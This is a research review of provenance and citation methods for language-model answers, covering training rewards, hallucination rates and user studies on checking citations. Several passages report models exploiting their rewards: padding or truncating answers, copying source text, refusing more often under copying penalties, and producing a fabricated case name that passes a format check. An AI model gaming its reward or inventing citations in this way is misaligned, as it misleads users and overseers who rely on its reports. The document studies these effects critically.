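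Inference is the hardest relation by every measure. GenProve scored 4.43 for quotations, 2.45 for compressions and 1.40 for inferences with the model judge, and 4.16, 2.57 and 1.94 with the human experts. No other model scored above 0.79 for inferences with the model judge or above 1.26 with the experts. Part of the drop comes from a scoring rule that gives a model zero for any relation that the reference uses and the model never does. A low score can therefore mean that the model cited the wrong premises or that it labelled its inferences as something else, and in both cases readers get the least help with inferences, which are the hardest claims to check.

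GenProve also identifies the right document much more reliably than the right sentence. Its F1 rose to 92.43 when Wei and colleagues ignored sentence numbers and relations.

Page images make the task harder still. In *VisProve*, from November 2026, Wei and colleagues trained a model to mark its evidence with boxes on the pages of scientific papers. Fine-tuning alone gave an F1 of 3.52 out of 100 for evidence with the right page, section, region and relation. They then added components that estimate where the evidence is and how it supports the answer, and feed these estimates to the model as it writes. This raised the score to only 5.48, although the F1 for finding the right pages was about 76. In one example, the model read a value from a chart correctly but cited the text beside it. Some of the mismatched boxes may still contain valid evidence, as in *GenProve*.

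### What reinforcement learning added

Wei and colleagues left out one part of the training at a time to find out which parts mattered. ROUGE-L and METEOR both measure how closely an answer matches the reference text, but METEOR gives more weight to covering everything in the reference.

| Training | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Provenance F1 | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 56.08 | 59.96 | 50.48 | 2.62 |
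| Fine-tuning, then both rewards | 57.25 | 59.39 | 51.21 | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning, then provenance reward only | 38.72 | 54.97 | 60.32 | 2.71 |
| Fine-tuning, then content reward only | 36.85 | 25.06 | 24.67 | 2.20 |

Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the gain in F1, from 32.53 to 50.48. Reinforcement learning with both rewards added 0.73, which is too little to mean much on a test set of this size.

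The judge's score rose much more, from 2.62 to 3.14, possibly because of how it is calculated. It averages five ratings, one for the text, one for provenance overall and one for each relation. Compression and inference therefore count as much as quotation, although they are much rarer. If the model learned to use these two labels correctly a little more often, the judge's score could rise a lot while F1 barely moved. Both relations also made up a larger share of the reinforcement learning examples than of the test set.

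Training on the provenance reward alone gave the best F1 in the table, 60.32, but worse answers. ROUGE-L fell sharply while METEOR fell only a little, which would happen if the answers still covered the reference but contained a lot of extra text. The provenance reward does not penalize extra sentences because it scores only the model's closest match for each reference sentence.

Training with the content reward alone seems to have caused the opposite problem. METEOR fell from 59.96 to 25.06, which suggests that the answers became very short. A model can get a high average score per sentence by writing only the one it is most likely to get right. Each reward therefore seems to limit how far a model can exploit the other, and provenance F1 alone is a poor guide for choosing a model.

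### Citing the outputs of tools

The evidence for an answer may also come from tools that the model calls. In *TRACER* (May 2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that uses seven tools, including text recognition, web search and a calculator, to answer questions about images. Each sentence of the answer has a record that names a tool call, quotes its output and states how that output relates to the sentence.

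In one example, the model had to find when a motorcycle manufacturer shown in a photo first entered racing. After fine-tuning, it called an image description tool, a text recognition tool and a web search. In its provenance records, it cited the image description for the manufacturer and the web search for the date, but it didn't cite the text recognition output. A list of tool calls would have made that output look like part of the evidence. After reinforcement learning, the model no longer called the text recognition tool for this question.

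For training, Yu and colleagues built the TRACE-BENCH dataset from existing sequences of tool calls. A model received each sequence and the correct answer, wrote a full response, then split it into sentences and attached provenance records. The model being trained therefore learned to cite while writing, using examples in which another model had added the citations after writing.

Several filters reduced 23,655 candidates to 14,183. One removes a piece of cited evidence and tests the answer again. If neither the answer nor the record changes, the filter discards the record, because the evidence may have been unnecessary. This resembles the deletion tests in the previous section, but is applied to training examples. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the trained model relies on what it cites. The filter can also discard sound records when two tools return the same fact.

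### All or nothing

TRACER's reward for an answer is

R = answer × trace × (1 + 0.5 × cited tool calls / all tool calls)

"Answer" is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. "Trace" is 1 only if every sentence has a record and every record passes three checks: the tool call exists, the quoted text is in its output, and the quotation supports the sentence in the way the relation specifies. A correct answer that cites two of its three tool calls gets 1.33. Without the uncited call, the same answer gets 1.5. With one invented quotation, it gets 0. Tool calls that supplied valid evidence for a successful answer also get a small extra credit.

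A strict rule like this can leave GRPO with little to learn from, because a group in which every answer fails has no differences to compare. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model first and chose training questions on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026), which trains search agents, uses a softer rule:

R = (1 − α) × answer + α × answer × citation score

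With α at 0.3, for example, a correct answer gets 0.7 with no useful citations and 1 with a perfect citation score. A wrong answer still gets 0, but one bad citation no longer reduces a correct answer's score to 0.

TRACER's results on 2,550 test questions were:

| Version of the model | Correct answers | Tool calls | Answers whose records all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tools, no training | 26.62% | 5,580 | no records |
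| Fine-tuned on tool use without provenance | 70.94% | 4,949 | no records |
| Fine-tuned with provenance | 73.56% | 4,034 | 77.53% |
| Fine-tuned with provenance, then reinforcement learning | 78.23% | 3,486 | 93.61% |

The full method answered 7.3 percentage points more questions correctly than fine-tuning without provenance, with 30% fewer tool calls. Provenance in the fine-tuning data accounts for 2.6 points of the accuracy gain, and reinforcement learning added the other 4.7. Accuracy was 75.13% without the citation term in the reward and 74.58% without the trace term. No version used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers alone, so some of those 4.7 points may come from the additional training rather than from provenance.

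Removing the trace term also lowered the share of answers with sound records only slightly, from 93.61% to 91.67%. The strict rule may matter less than it seems because the citation term, which counts a tool call only if a valid record cites it, also rewards valid records. The scores in the last column of the table come from a model that applied much the same checks as the reward, so those scores partly measure how well TRACER learned to pass them.

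### Claims that are easy to cite

Both rewards could teach a model to prefer claims with simple evidence. Under TRACER's rule, each extra record is another chance to lose the whole reward, so a model can raise its reward by explaining less. If each record passes 95% of the time and errors are independent, an answer with two records passes 90% of the time and one with six passes 74% of the time.

The rule also discourages models from stating what the evidence leaves open. An answer about the tribunal's decision date should say that it assumes the 40 days are calendar days. But no passage states this, so a sentence about it could not have a valid record, and the whole answer would score zero. The same applies to a sentence saying that the decision names no judge. *GenProve*'s content reward limits this risk by scoring the answer against a reference, but it cannot encourage a caveat that the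 reference omits.

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler reward, the share of an answer's sentences that the source passages support. Qwen3.5-9B was trained with GRPO and no penalty for moving away from its starting version. The reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9, but the share of copied words also rose, from 38.8% to 72.8%. The average answer shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share of expected short answers that the model's answers contained fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. Copying is a safe way to earn this reward because the passages almost always support a copied sentence. Before training, the sentences that the model wrote in its own words lacked support 3.7 times as often as copied ones.

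The usual remedies for copying made the model refuse more questions. A penalty for moving away from the original model kept copying at its original level but raised refusals from 6.1% to 14.7%. With a penalty for copying, the model refused 64.5% of the questions. Pham and colleagues had more success rewarding individual sentences. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the model did not copy it, and it adds information beyond the question. Training compares each sentence with all the others the model wrote for that question, so a copied sentence earns no credit for appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, this method lowered the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%, and the models wrote 46% more supported sentences of their own.

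Whether copying is a fault depends on the task. Copying is what the reader wants for an extracted field such as the hearing date, but in summaries and inferences it means that the model leaves out the harder claims. Pham and colleagues' method also gives no credit for declining to answer. Their models refused less often even when the passages did not contain the answer, which is a serious drawback for anyone who needs "not stated" as a possible output.

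Rewarding the mere appearance of citations is worse. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose reward encouraged citations. Citations per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609, and every case name in an 84-question test passed a format check. One of those names was "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*.

Rewards can also depend on whether the evidence is sufficient. In *REFACT*, Jin, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to restate facts from long documents while reasoning. A reward for restating only facts that annotators had marked as relevant lowered the average answer score from 54.8 to 54.4 for one model and from 57.5 to 56.5 for the other. Adding a second reward, which required another model to reach the correct answer from the cited text alone, raised the scores to 55.3 and 58.4. The differences are small, but the second reward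 discourages citing easy facts that do not settle the question.

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang et al., 2025) uses a reward that doesn't require reference citations. The reward is high if the model becomes less likely to give the same response when the cited text is removed, and remains likely to give it when only that text is present. This raised citation F1 by up to 5.3 points on a set of long-document tasks. The reward can credit valid evidence that reference citations would have missed. But like the deletion-based scores in the previous section, it can undervalue a correct citation when the model can answer without the document.

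A team that trains a model this way should compare its answers on the same documents before and after training. If the later answers are shorter, contain a smaller share of inferences, or include fewer correct "not stated" responses, that would suggest the model is avoiding claims that are hard to cite, even if its provenance score has improved.

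## Effect on the rate of hallucination

A model can learn to cite the right sentences and still write as many unsupported claims as before, so a better provenance score doesn't necessarily mean fewer hallucinations. Provenance could reduce errors in four ways:

- **The model writes fewer unsupported claims.** If it has to quote section 2 of the tribunal's decision, it may copy the hearing date from there instead of recalling a different one.
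- **The model answers "not stated" more often.** It finds nothing to quote for the judge, so it doesn't return R. Halloran.
- **A check removes bad claims.** The model returns R. Halloran anyway, and software rejects the name because no passage supports it.
- **A person corrects the claim** after opening the cited section.

Most studies measure only one or two of these effects. The evidence is strongest for checks and weakest for the idea that models invent less when they have to cite support for their claims.

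### Five outcomes for one field

*BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) describes a system that combines all four. It collects facts such as a battery's chemistry and capacity from the web pages and papers that accompany public datasets on battery ageing. The prompt forbids guesses from general knowledge, such as inferring the chemistry from a dataset's name. The model must quote its source for every value or answer "not stated". Software then rejects any value whose quotation does not occur in the source, and people review the values in which the model has low confidence.

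The paper defines four outcomes. If the source states a value, the model can return the correct value or a wrong one. If the source doesn't state a value, the model can correctly abstain, or it can return a value anyway, which the paper calls a hallucination. This definition is narrower than the usual one for document tasks, which also counts wrong values, such as an incorrect hearing date, as hallucinations.

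Zhu, Wang and Wen give no figures for these outcomes. Their results describe the collection, which has 41 registered datasets, 12 of them fully curated. They expect the search for quotations to make most hallucinations detectable, but they report no test of this.

In a fifth outcome, the source states the value but the model answers "not stated". *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extraction from complex documents, counts missed values as omissions, separately from hallucinations. An omission leaves true information out of a database rather than adding false information, as a hallucination does.

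The distinction matters because a demand for evidence can turn one kind of error into the other. Suppose a model looks for the judge's name in 100 decisions, of which 70 give it. These invented figures show what might happen:

| Outcome | No quotation required | Quotation required |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 62 | 55 |
| Wrong name, although the decision gives the right one | 5 | 2 |
| "Not stated", although the decision gives the name | 3 | 13 |
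| Name returned, although the decision gives none | 12 | 4 |
| Correct "not stated" | 18 | 26 |

The number of right answers rises only from 80 to 81. The number of names with no basis in the decision falls from 12 to 4, but the model misses ten more names that it could have found. Reporting only one of these figures would be misleading.

### The same task with and without evidence

Few studies give a model the same extraction task with and without a demand for evidence, and their results are mixed. Lu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) come closest to this comparison in *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* They used six open models to extract data from 90 papers on intercropping (growing two or more crops together) and compared the output with records compiled by people. Each record had 42 fields, such as sowing dates and yields.

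In the direct method, the model read the whole paper and filled in the records. In a two-step workflow, it first copied out the passages containing relevant values, tagged each value with its field name, and dropped the rest of the paper. A second call then filled in the records from the tagged passages. The researchers also tried a more elaborate system with several agents.

The direct method scored highest with all six models, partly because it returned usable output for more papers than the two-step workflow. On papers where all three methods returned records, the direct method scored highest with four models. The two-step workflow was slightly better with one model, and the agents with another. Lu and colleagues examined eight papers closely and found that the two-step workflow sometimes lost context. For instance, a yield in a table is hard to interpret if the first step has dropped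 the paragraph that describes the treatment.

This is good evidence against making a model work only from its own excerpts. It says less about asking for evidence in general, because both methods had a field for where in the paper the data came from. The results also don't show which method hallucinated less, because Lu and colleagues combined three measures into one score:

score = 2SFC / (SF + C)

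Here S is the average similarity between the extracted values and the reference values. F is the share of extracted values for which the reference has any value, and C is the share of reference values for which the model returned something. With the hypothetical figures in the table above, the score would fall from 0.862 to 0.856 even though the model returns far fewer baseless names.

Training has produced a similar result. *C²-Cite* (2026) compares fine-tuning on the same data with and without citations, and the model's answers were less correct with them. *C²-Cite* suggests that citation markers disrupt the writing patterns a model has already learned, and presents a training method meant to avoid this. But the comparison measures omissions rather than hallucinations, because its correctness scores count how many of the expected answers appear in the response, and an additional invented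 sentence would not lower them.

Models also don't reliably omit a claim when they have no quotation for it. Zhang and colleagues told models to follow every clinical claim with a quotation, yet GPT-4.1 mini gave no citation for about half of its claims. The study didn't test the models without the instruction, so it can't show whether the instruction reduced the number of unsupported claims.

Yeginbergen and colleagues compared how well models answered with different citation methods. Prompting alone scored highest on yes/no questions, but the models left out the citations on those questions. Overall, citations helped most with short answers that are easy to verify and less with long ones. The stricter methods also caused refusals. These can happen even when the answer is in the documents, so they are not evidence that a model has become better at recognizing missing information.

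### Letting software copy the text

The surest way to prevent invented wording is to stop the model from writing the answer. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about British clinical guidelines. In its line-selection method, the model sees the guideline with numbered lines and returns only the numbers of the relevant lines, and software assembles the answer from them.

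Line selection did better than asking the model to copy out sentences, and its answers contained up to 95% of the medical terms in the reference answers. The advantage may be partly due to the test, because the researchers built the reference answers for one of the three sets of guidelines by selecting lines. Other methods sometimes did better on more verbose documents.

Another prompt asked for the smallest safe set of sentences, each with a label explaining why it was needed. This made the answers more precise but caused systematic omissions, and a version with several filtering stages made the problem worse. Such omissions matter in a clinical guideline because leaving out a warning can be as dangerous as inventing a dose.

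Line selection also can't produce inferred claims. It could return sections 2 and 5 of the tribunal's decision, but the reader would have to calculate the date, 26 February 2012, from them. It can also select the wrong line, even though the line's address is valid.

### Training on quotations

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Detail Hallucinations in Long-Context Regulatory Understanding via Targeted Preference Optimization*, trained models to get the details of regulations right. Their test, DetailBench, draws on 172 real regulatory documents and 150 synthetic ones. It checks five kinds of detail: the number in a limit, its unit, what the rule covers, how binding it is ("shall" or "should") and the conditions under which it applies.

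One question concerns a hydrogen storage facility that operates at 75.0 MPa. The standard allows at most 70.0 MPa, but the untrained model copied 75.0 from the question and gave it as the limit.

The training uses pairs of answers that differ in a single detail, such as "70 MPa" and "75 MPa", and makes the model prefer the correct one. It also teaches the model to reproduce the right quotation for each piece of evidence. The researchers tested which parts mattered by leaving out one at a time. The detail error rate is the share of details the model got wrong, and evidence F1 measures how well its citations match the reference citations.

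| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Detail error rate | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Full method | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Without training on quotations | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| Without the single-detail pairs | 0.15 | 0.64 |

The fall in the error rate from 0.28 to 0.11 is large, but training on quotations accounts for very little of it. Leaving out this training raised the error rate by 0.01, about as much as the full method's results varied between runs. This makes sense because the training gives the model the correct document and segment and teaches it to write the matching quotation, but doesn't directly teach it to take the number in its answer from that quotation. The single-detail pairs improved the citations at least as much as training on quotations did.

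Every version in the table still had to cite evidence, so the comparison tests only the training. The error rate also covers only details in the reference answers, so it would not change if a model invented an entire requirement. The study therefore measures whether the model gets stated details right, but gives little evidence about whether it invents requirements or answers "not stated" when it should.

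### Removing claims that fail a check

The best scorer in the refugee study caught about 86% of hallucinated values, which suggests that removing the values it flags would lower the error rate considerably. In *VeriCite*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how checking affects complete answers. Their system first writes an answer with citations, and an entailment model deletes every statement that its cited passages don't support. The system then answers the question again from each useful passage separately and checks those statements too. Finally, the language model combines the remaining statements into one answer.

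The researchers ran the system with and without the entailment check, using Llama3-8B on the ambiguous questions in ASQA:

| Version | Expected answers found | Statements supported by their citations | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the check | 41.63% | 81.13% | 77.73 |
| Without the check | 41.59% | 70.99% | 68.91 |

Removing the check barely changed answer correctness. Correctness here means the share of expected short answers that appear in the response, so a response with all the expected names and three invented sentences would get a perfect score. The middle column is closer to a hallucination rate. By that measure, the share of unsupported statements rose from 19% to 29% without the check.

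Even that figure measures hallucination imperfectly. A statement counts as unsupported if the model cites the wrong passage, even if another passage supports it. These citation scores are also usually calculated with TRUE, the same entailment model that VeriCite uses for its check. If TRUE wrongly accepts a statement during the check, it will probably accept it again during scoring.

A check can also delete correct values. *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes a collection of facts that a model extracted from published reviews and a later stage verified against verbatim passages. The researchers compared samples with the original PDFs and found that the verification stage had often blanked fields the model had extracted correctly, mainly when the information was not in one continuous passage. A check like this would keep the hearing date in the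 tribunal's decision but could delete the correctly calculated decision date.

### Checking in a separate call

Asking the model to check its answer in the same prompt takes less compute than running a separate check, and it sometimes works. *Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025) compares two prompts for finding when a patient's symptoms began. Adding a self-verification step to the examples in the prompt raised F1 from 0.86 to 0.94. The comparison covers only one field, and the higher F1 could mean that the model invented fewer values, missed fewer, or both.

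Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, compared both approaches on a different task, in which a model decides whether a piece of program code has a security flaw. An analysis program supplies notes about the code, and the researchers replaced some of these with false assurances. A note might say that line 12 checks whether a number is negative, for example, when line 12 does something else. This closely resembles a provenance record with a real location and a false claim. The researchers then tried several ways to stop the model from trusting such notes:

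| Change | Effect on accuracy with false assurances |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +0.11, not significant |
| Print the cited line next to the note | no effect |
| Reword assurances as claims to verify | +0.18, but only +0.08 and not significant on new code |
| Check each claim in a separate call and show which ones failed | +0.12 on new code (0.54 to 0.66, p = 0.002) |

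Quoting and the separate check produced almost equal gains, so the study does not show that quoting is useless. But the researchers tested the separate check more thoroughly. It worked on code they had not used to develop it, in a test they had specified in advance. They never repeated the quoting test on new code, and the result for rewording shows how much an early gain can shrink.

The separate check seems to help because models can recognize false assurances but often don't check for them unprompted. In the ordinary task, one model disputed false assurances in only 28% of its answers. When a separate call asked the same model to check each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and only 2% of the true ones. It was much less reliable with warnings that a safeguard was missing. It wrongly refuted 45% of the true warnings, so removing every claim that failed the check would have removed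 many of them.

During development, showing the model which claims had failed also raised accuracy more than hiding them did, by 0.13 compared with 0.06. An extraction system could do the same by marking a rejected value as rejected instead of leaving the field blank.

The separate check doubles the number of calls to the model. It didn't reduce the first model's accuracy when the notes were true. A second model's gain with false assurances was only 0.06, which was not significant. The study measures how models treat false evidence from a tool, so the gain when extracting facts from documents could be larger or smaller.

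### What provenance cannot repair

Omitted facts have no provenance record to check. Stricter evidence requirements can lead to more omissions, as the blanked fields in the collection of systematic reviews show.

Provenance tracking can't correct an error in the document. If a clerk typed 2012 instead of 2011 in section 2, the model should return 2012, with an exact quotation and the right location. This is not a hallucination, because the document supports the claim. Someone who later finds the error can use the provenance record to trace the wrong date to section 2.

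The problem is more serious when a model wrote the document. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) describes an encyclopedia of about 410,000 tropical plants, aquatic species and exotic pets. One language model wrote the descriptions, and a second extracted traits such as size, preferred temperature and toxicity from them. The second model had to support each value with a quotation from the description or return nothing, and software searched the text for each quotation.

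Of 10.8 million possible values, the model left 37.5% blank and the text search rejected another 9.5%. These high rates don't show how much hallucination the system prevented. Wang doesn't report how many of the blanks were correct, and the search could reject a correct value because the model had altered a word in the quotation. Wang also didn't run the model without requiring quotations.

Wang examined 100 of the 5.5 million stored records and judged that the quotation supported the value in every one. But both the search and Wang's check compared the values only with text that the first model had written. If that model described a poisonous plant as harmless, the second model could quote the sentence exactly and the record would pass both. The collection has about 19,000 values for toxicity to people or pets, and none of its records had gone through the planned human review when Wang published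 it.

Wang acknowledges this limit and does not claim that individual records are correct. A reader who follows the quotation back to the encyclopedia will find the sentence and may take it as confirmation. To prevent this, the provenance record should also include a note that a model wrote the source text and, where possible, links to the sources that model used. Someone would still need to check the toxicity values against an independent source before a pet owner could safely rely on them.

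## How people use provenance to catch errors

Automatic checks miss some errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 fields, 80 of them wrong, the best checker missed 11 of the wrong values. A person could catch those, but only by reading the cited passages and noticing that they don't match the values.

A study of whether provenance helps reviewers catch errors has to measure separately how long reviewers take, how often they are right when the model is right, and how often they are right when the model is wrong. A single accuracy figure can mislead because most of a good model's answers are right. If a model gets about 920 of 1,000 fields right, a reviewer who accepts them all without reading anything is about 92% accurate but catches no errors.

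### How often people look

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the software replaced the citations with random ones from other people's questions.

People rated answers with citations as more trustworthy than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones but, according to the abstract, still more than answers with none. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with a sample representative of the US population, also found that links and citations raised trust in AI search even when they were incorrect or invented.

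In a study by Ding and colleagues, participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them. The study counted a check whenever a participant moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address, which doesn't require reading the evidence. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 (42.1%) did this at least once. Participants trusted the checked answers less, but the study can't show whether their doubt came before or after the check.

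People describe themselves as more careful than this. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), 94.7% said they verify answers some of the time. That may well be true, since the figure would include someone who checks only one answer in ten.

### Sources and explanations

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether sources help people reject wrong answers. They gave each of 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to three web pages, or with both.

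| Theta's answer came with | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong | Minutes when right | Minutes when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 21.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

Sources made people slower but more accurate, whether Theta was right or wrong. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often in both cases, which raised their accuracy when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong. When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit.

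Even with sources alone, people accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. One reason is that the study used questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants would have guessed anyway.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When people did click, they were right on 37.0% of Theta's wrong answers, compared with 24.2% when they did not. The people who clicked may already have been more careful, so the links may have helped less than this difference suggests. Most people who clicked still accepted the wrong answer, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. A link to a whole web page leaves the reader to find the relevant sentence, which a citation to the passage would avoid.

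Some explanations helped people notice errors. For the question about Brazil, Theta's wrong answer was "yes", but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at only about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People were right 30.3% of the time when they saw one of these, compared with 16.7% for consistent explanations. The comparison rests on three questions, which may have been easier than the others. Still, it is a good reason to list the numbers behind an inference in the explanation field.

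### Highlights and links

Highlights can speed up checking but make people worse at finding errors. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) prompted models to repeat each question with tags around its key facts, then tag the matching words in the answer. The interface showed the tagged text as coloured highlights. In a user study, 63 students each judged ten answers to maths and reading questions, with up to two minutes for each. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

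| Version | Average seconds | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 62.38 | 78.82% | 72.21% |
| With highlights | 47.26 | 84.48% | 54.83% |

With highlights, students checked answers nearly 25% faster but caught far fewer of the wrong ones. If the two groups were about the same size, the reported variation between students suggests that the drop on wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance, while the smaller gain on right answers could be.

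Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. At the rates in the table, a reviewer of the 1,000 fields would wrongly reject 143 correct values with highlights, compared with 195 without, and overall accuracy would rise from 78% to 82%. But the reviewer would also miss 36 errors instead of 22, which makes overall accuracy a poor goal for error checking.

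In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) got the opposite result with links between a summary and its source. Their participants read medical notes beside summaries by GPT-4. Hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the corresponding passage in the note. The analysis covered 20 people, most of them from a patient and family advisory council, who answered some questions with the links and others without.

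When the summaries contained hallucinations, participants answered 70% of the questions correctly with the links and 12.5% without. They were also faster with the links, taking 1.8 minutes compared with 2.9 without. When experts had verified the summaries, accuracy was 90% with the links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were again faster with the links.

The kind of error probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. One medical summary included the claim that the doctor had requested tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure, but in the linked line of the note, the doctor had written that the patient's hypertension was stable. The link let the reader see the contradiction. The highlights in *HoT* instead marked facts that the answer had taken from the question. If the model copied every number correctly but then reasoned incorrectly,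 the highlights drew attention to the correct parts.

The tasks differed too. Kambhamettu and colleagues wrote questions that participants could answer only by noticing and resolving the conflict between the summary and the note, so they had a reason to compare the two. People who read a summary only for its content may never use the links. The notes were also short, typically about 300 words.

If this account is right, links to the source help most with extracted claims, where the reader can compare the claim with the passage. For an inferred claim such as the tribunal's decision date, the reader could use links to sections 2 and 5 to confirm both premises. But after seeing that both quotations match, the reader might accept 26 February 2012 without checking whether the 40 days are calendar days.

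### The full document, passages or an explanation

The study closest to checking extracted fields is by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at the Australian research agency CSIRO. They asked 162 US adults without special training to check a table of facts from three news articles about threatened animals. The table had 15 AI-generated answers about details such as where the reported research took place and what it found. The researchers had prompted the model to write plausible but incorrect versions, which made up about 30% of the answers participants saw. For example, one article's correct main finding was that feeding predators reduced attacks on nests from 53% to 22%. The false answer was that breeding success rose by 35%.

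Each participant had one kind of support: the full article as a PDF, the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, or a language model's explanation. The first three columns of figures below come from the study. The last two are estimates, because accuracy on wrong answers appears only in a chart.

| Support | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
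|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 81% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 40% |

The estimates follow from the other columns. Let a be the share of right answers that people accept and b the share of wrong answers that they accept. If exactly 30% of the answers are wrong, then

answers accepted = 0.7a + 0.3b

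overall accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − b)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives 0.3 − 0.6b. For the explanation group, that difference is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so b is about 0.6, and people rejected only about 40% of the wrong answers.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and explanations were the fastest option, so these results alone might have justified recommending them. But the explanation group was significantly worse than both other groups at rejecting wrong answers. Its members also reported more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, although they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

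This was an unfair test of the explanations, however, because the model was prompted to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, and its explanations only sometimes disputed them. Participants had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A checker that looked for errors should do better. The result applies most directly to systems in which a model justifies its own answer, as when it writes the explanation in a provenance record.

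Passages saved 13 seconds per answer, and people who used them caught at least as many errors as people with the full article, but they rejected more right answers. The software searched for passages using the words of the answer, so the passages did not always contain enough evidence to confirm it. At these rates, a reviewer of the 1,000 fields would miss about 15 errors with passages and 48 with explanations, but would reject about 146 correct values with passages and 18 with explanations. A reviewer who finds a passage unconvincing should therefore open the full document before deleting the value.

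For simple answers, such as a location, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy. Lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, needed the most text. For these, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations, but not significantly more accurate than people with passages. Irons and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory.

The study also left out articles for which participants had barely opened the supporting information. It therefore measures how well people judge when they look at that information, and the experiments of Ding and Kim suggest that many people would not look at it. Professionals who know the subject and have a stake in the data may also behave differently from paid volunteers.

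### Trust and behaviour

An interface can make people more suspicious without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that splits a model's answer and the source papers into single claims and matches them. Matched claims appear on green-blue cards, and relevant claims that the answer left out appear on red ones. Few other interfaces address omissions.

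In a test of PaperTrail, 26 researchers and engineers at NASA used it for one task and an ordinary citation interface for another. They had about 20 minutes per task to improve a 300-word text that a model had written about four papers on Mars missions. Their average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary citations, but they edited the text about as much in both cases. They also rated PaperTrail as harder to use.

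The study measured reliance as

reliance = 1 − (word edits / words in the longer version)

after removing common words such as "the". A score of 1 means no edits. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations, a difference that was not significant.

This measure counts edits but not whether they corrected anything. Correcting one wrong number in a text with 150 content words lowers the score only to 0.993, although that may be the edit that matters. PaperTrail could therefore have helped people catch more errors without changing the average. Participants' comments make this seem unlikely, as more than half mentioned the lack of time. One wrote that the time limit had made them depend more on the AI and check less. Others complained about slow responses and a cluttered screen.

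In *Traceable Text*, provenance links raised the share of correct answers from 12.5% to 70%, but participants reported feeling no more confident in their answers. A questionnaire about trust or confidence would therefore not have detected the improvement.

Warren and colleagues measured only attitudes, but on a much larger scale. In June 2025, 5,151 US adults each looked at a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, another indicator or no indicator.

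The participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63, even though the wrong drug dose was five times too high. Those who saw a confidence indicator rated answers marked "high confidence" at 3.77 and answers marked "low confidence" at 3.62, a difference of about the same size. The type of indicator had small effects on trust, which disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Participants saw screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so the experiment doesn't show whether indicators lead people to check them.

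### Labels are still untested

None of these experiments showed reviewers the labels "extracted" and "inferred", and there seems to be no published test of whether such labels help people catch errors. The case for them still rests on the argument that extracted and inferred claims need different checks.

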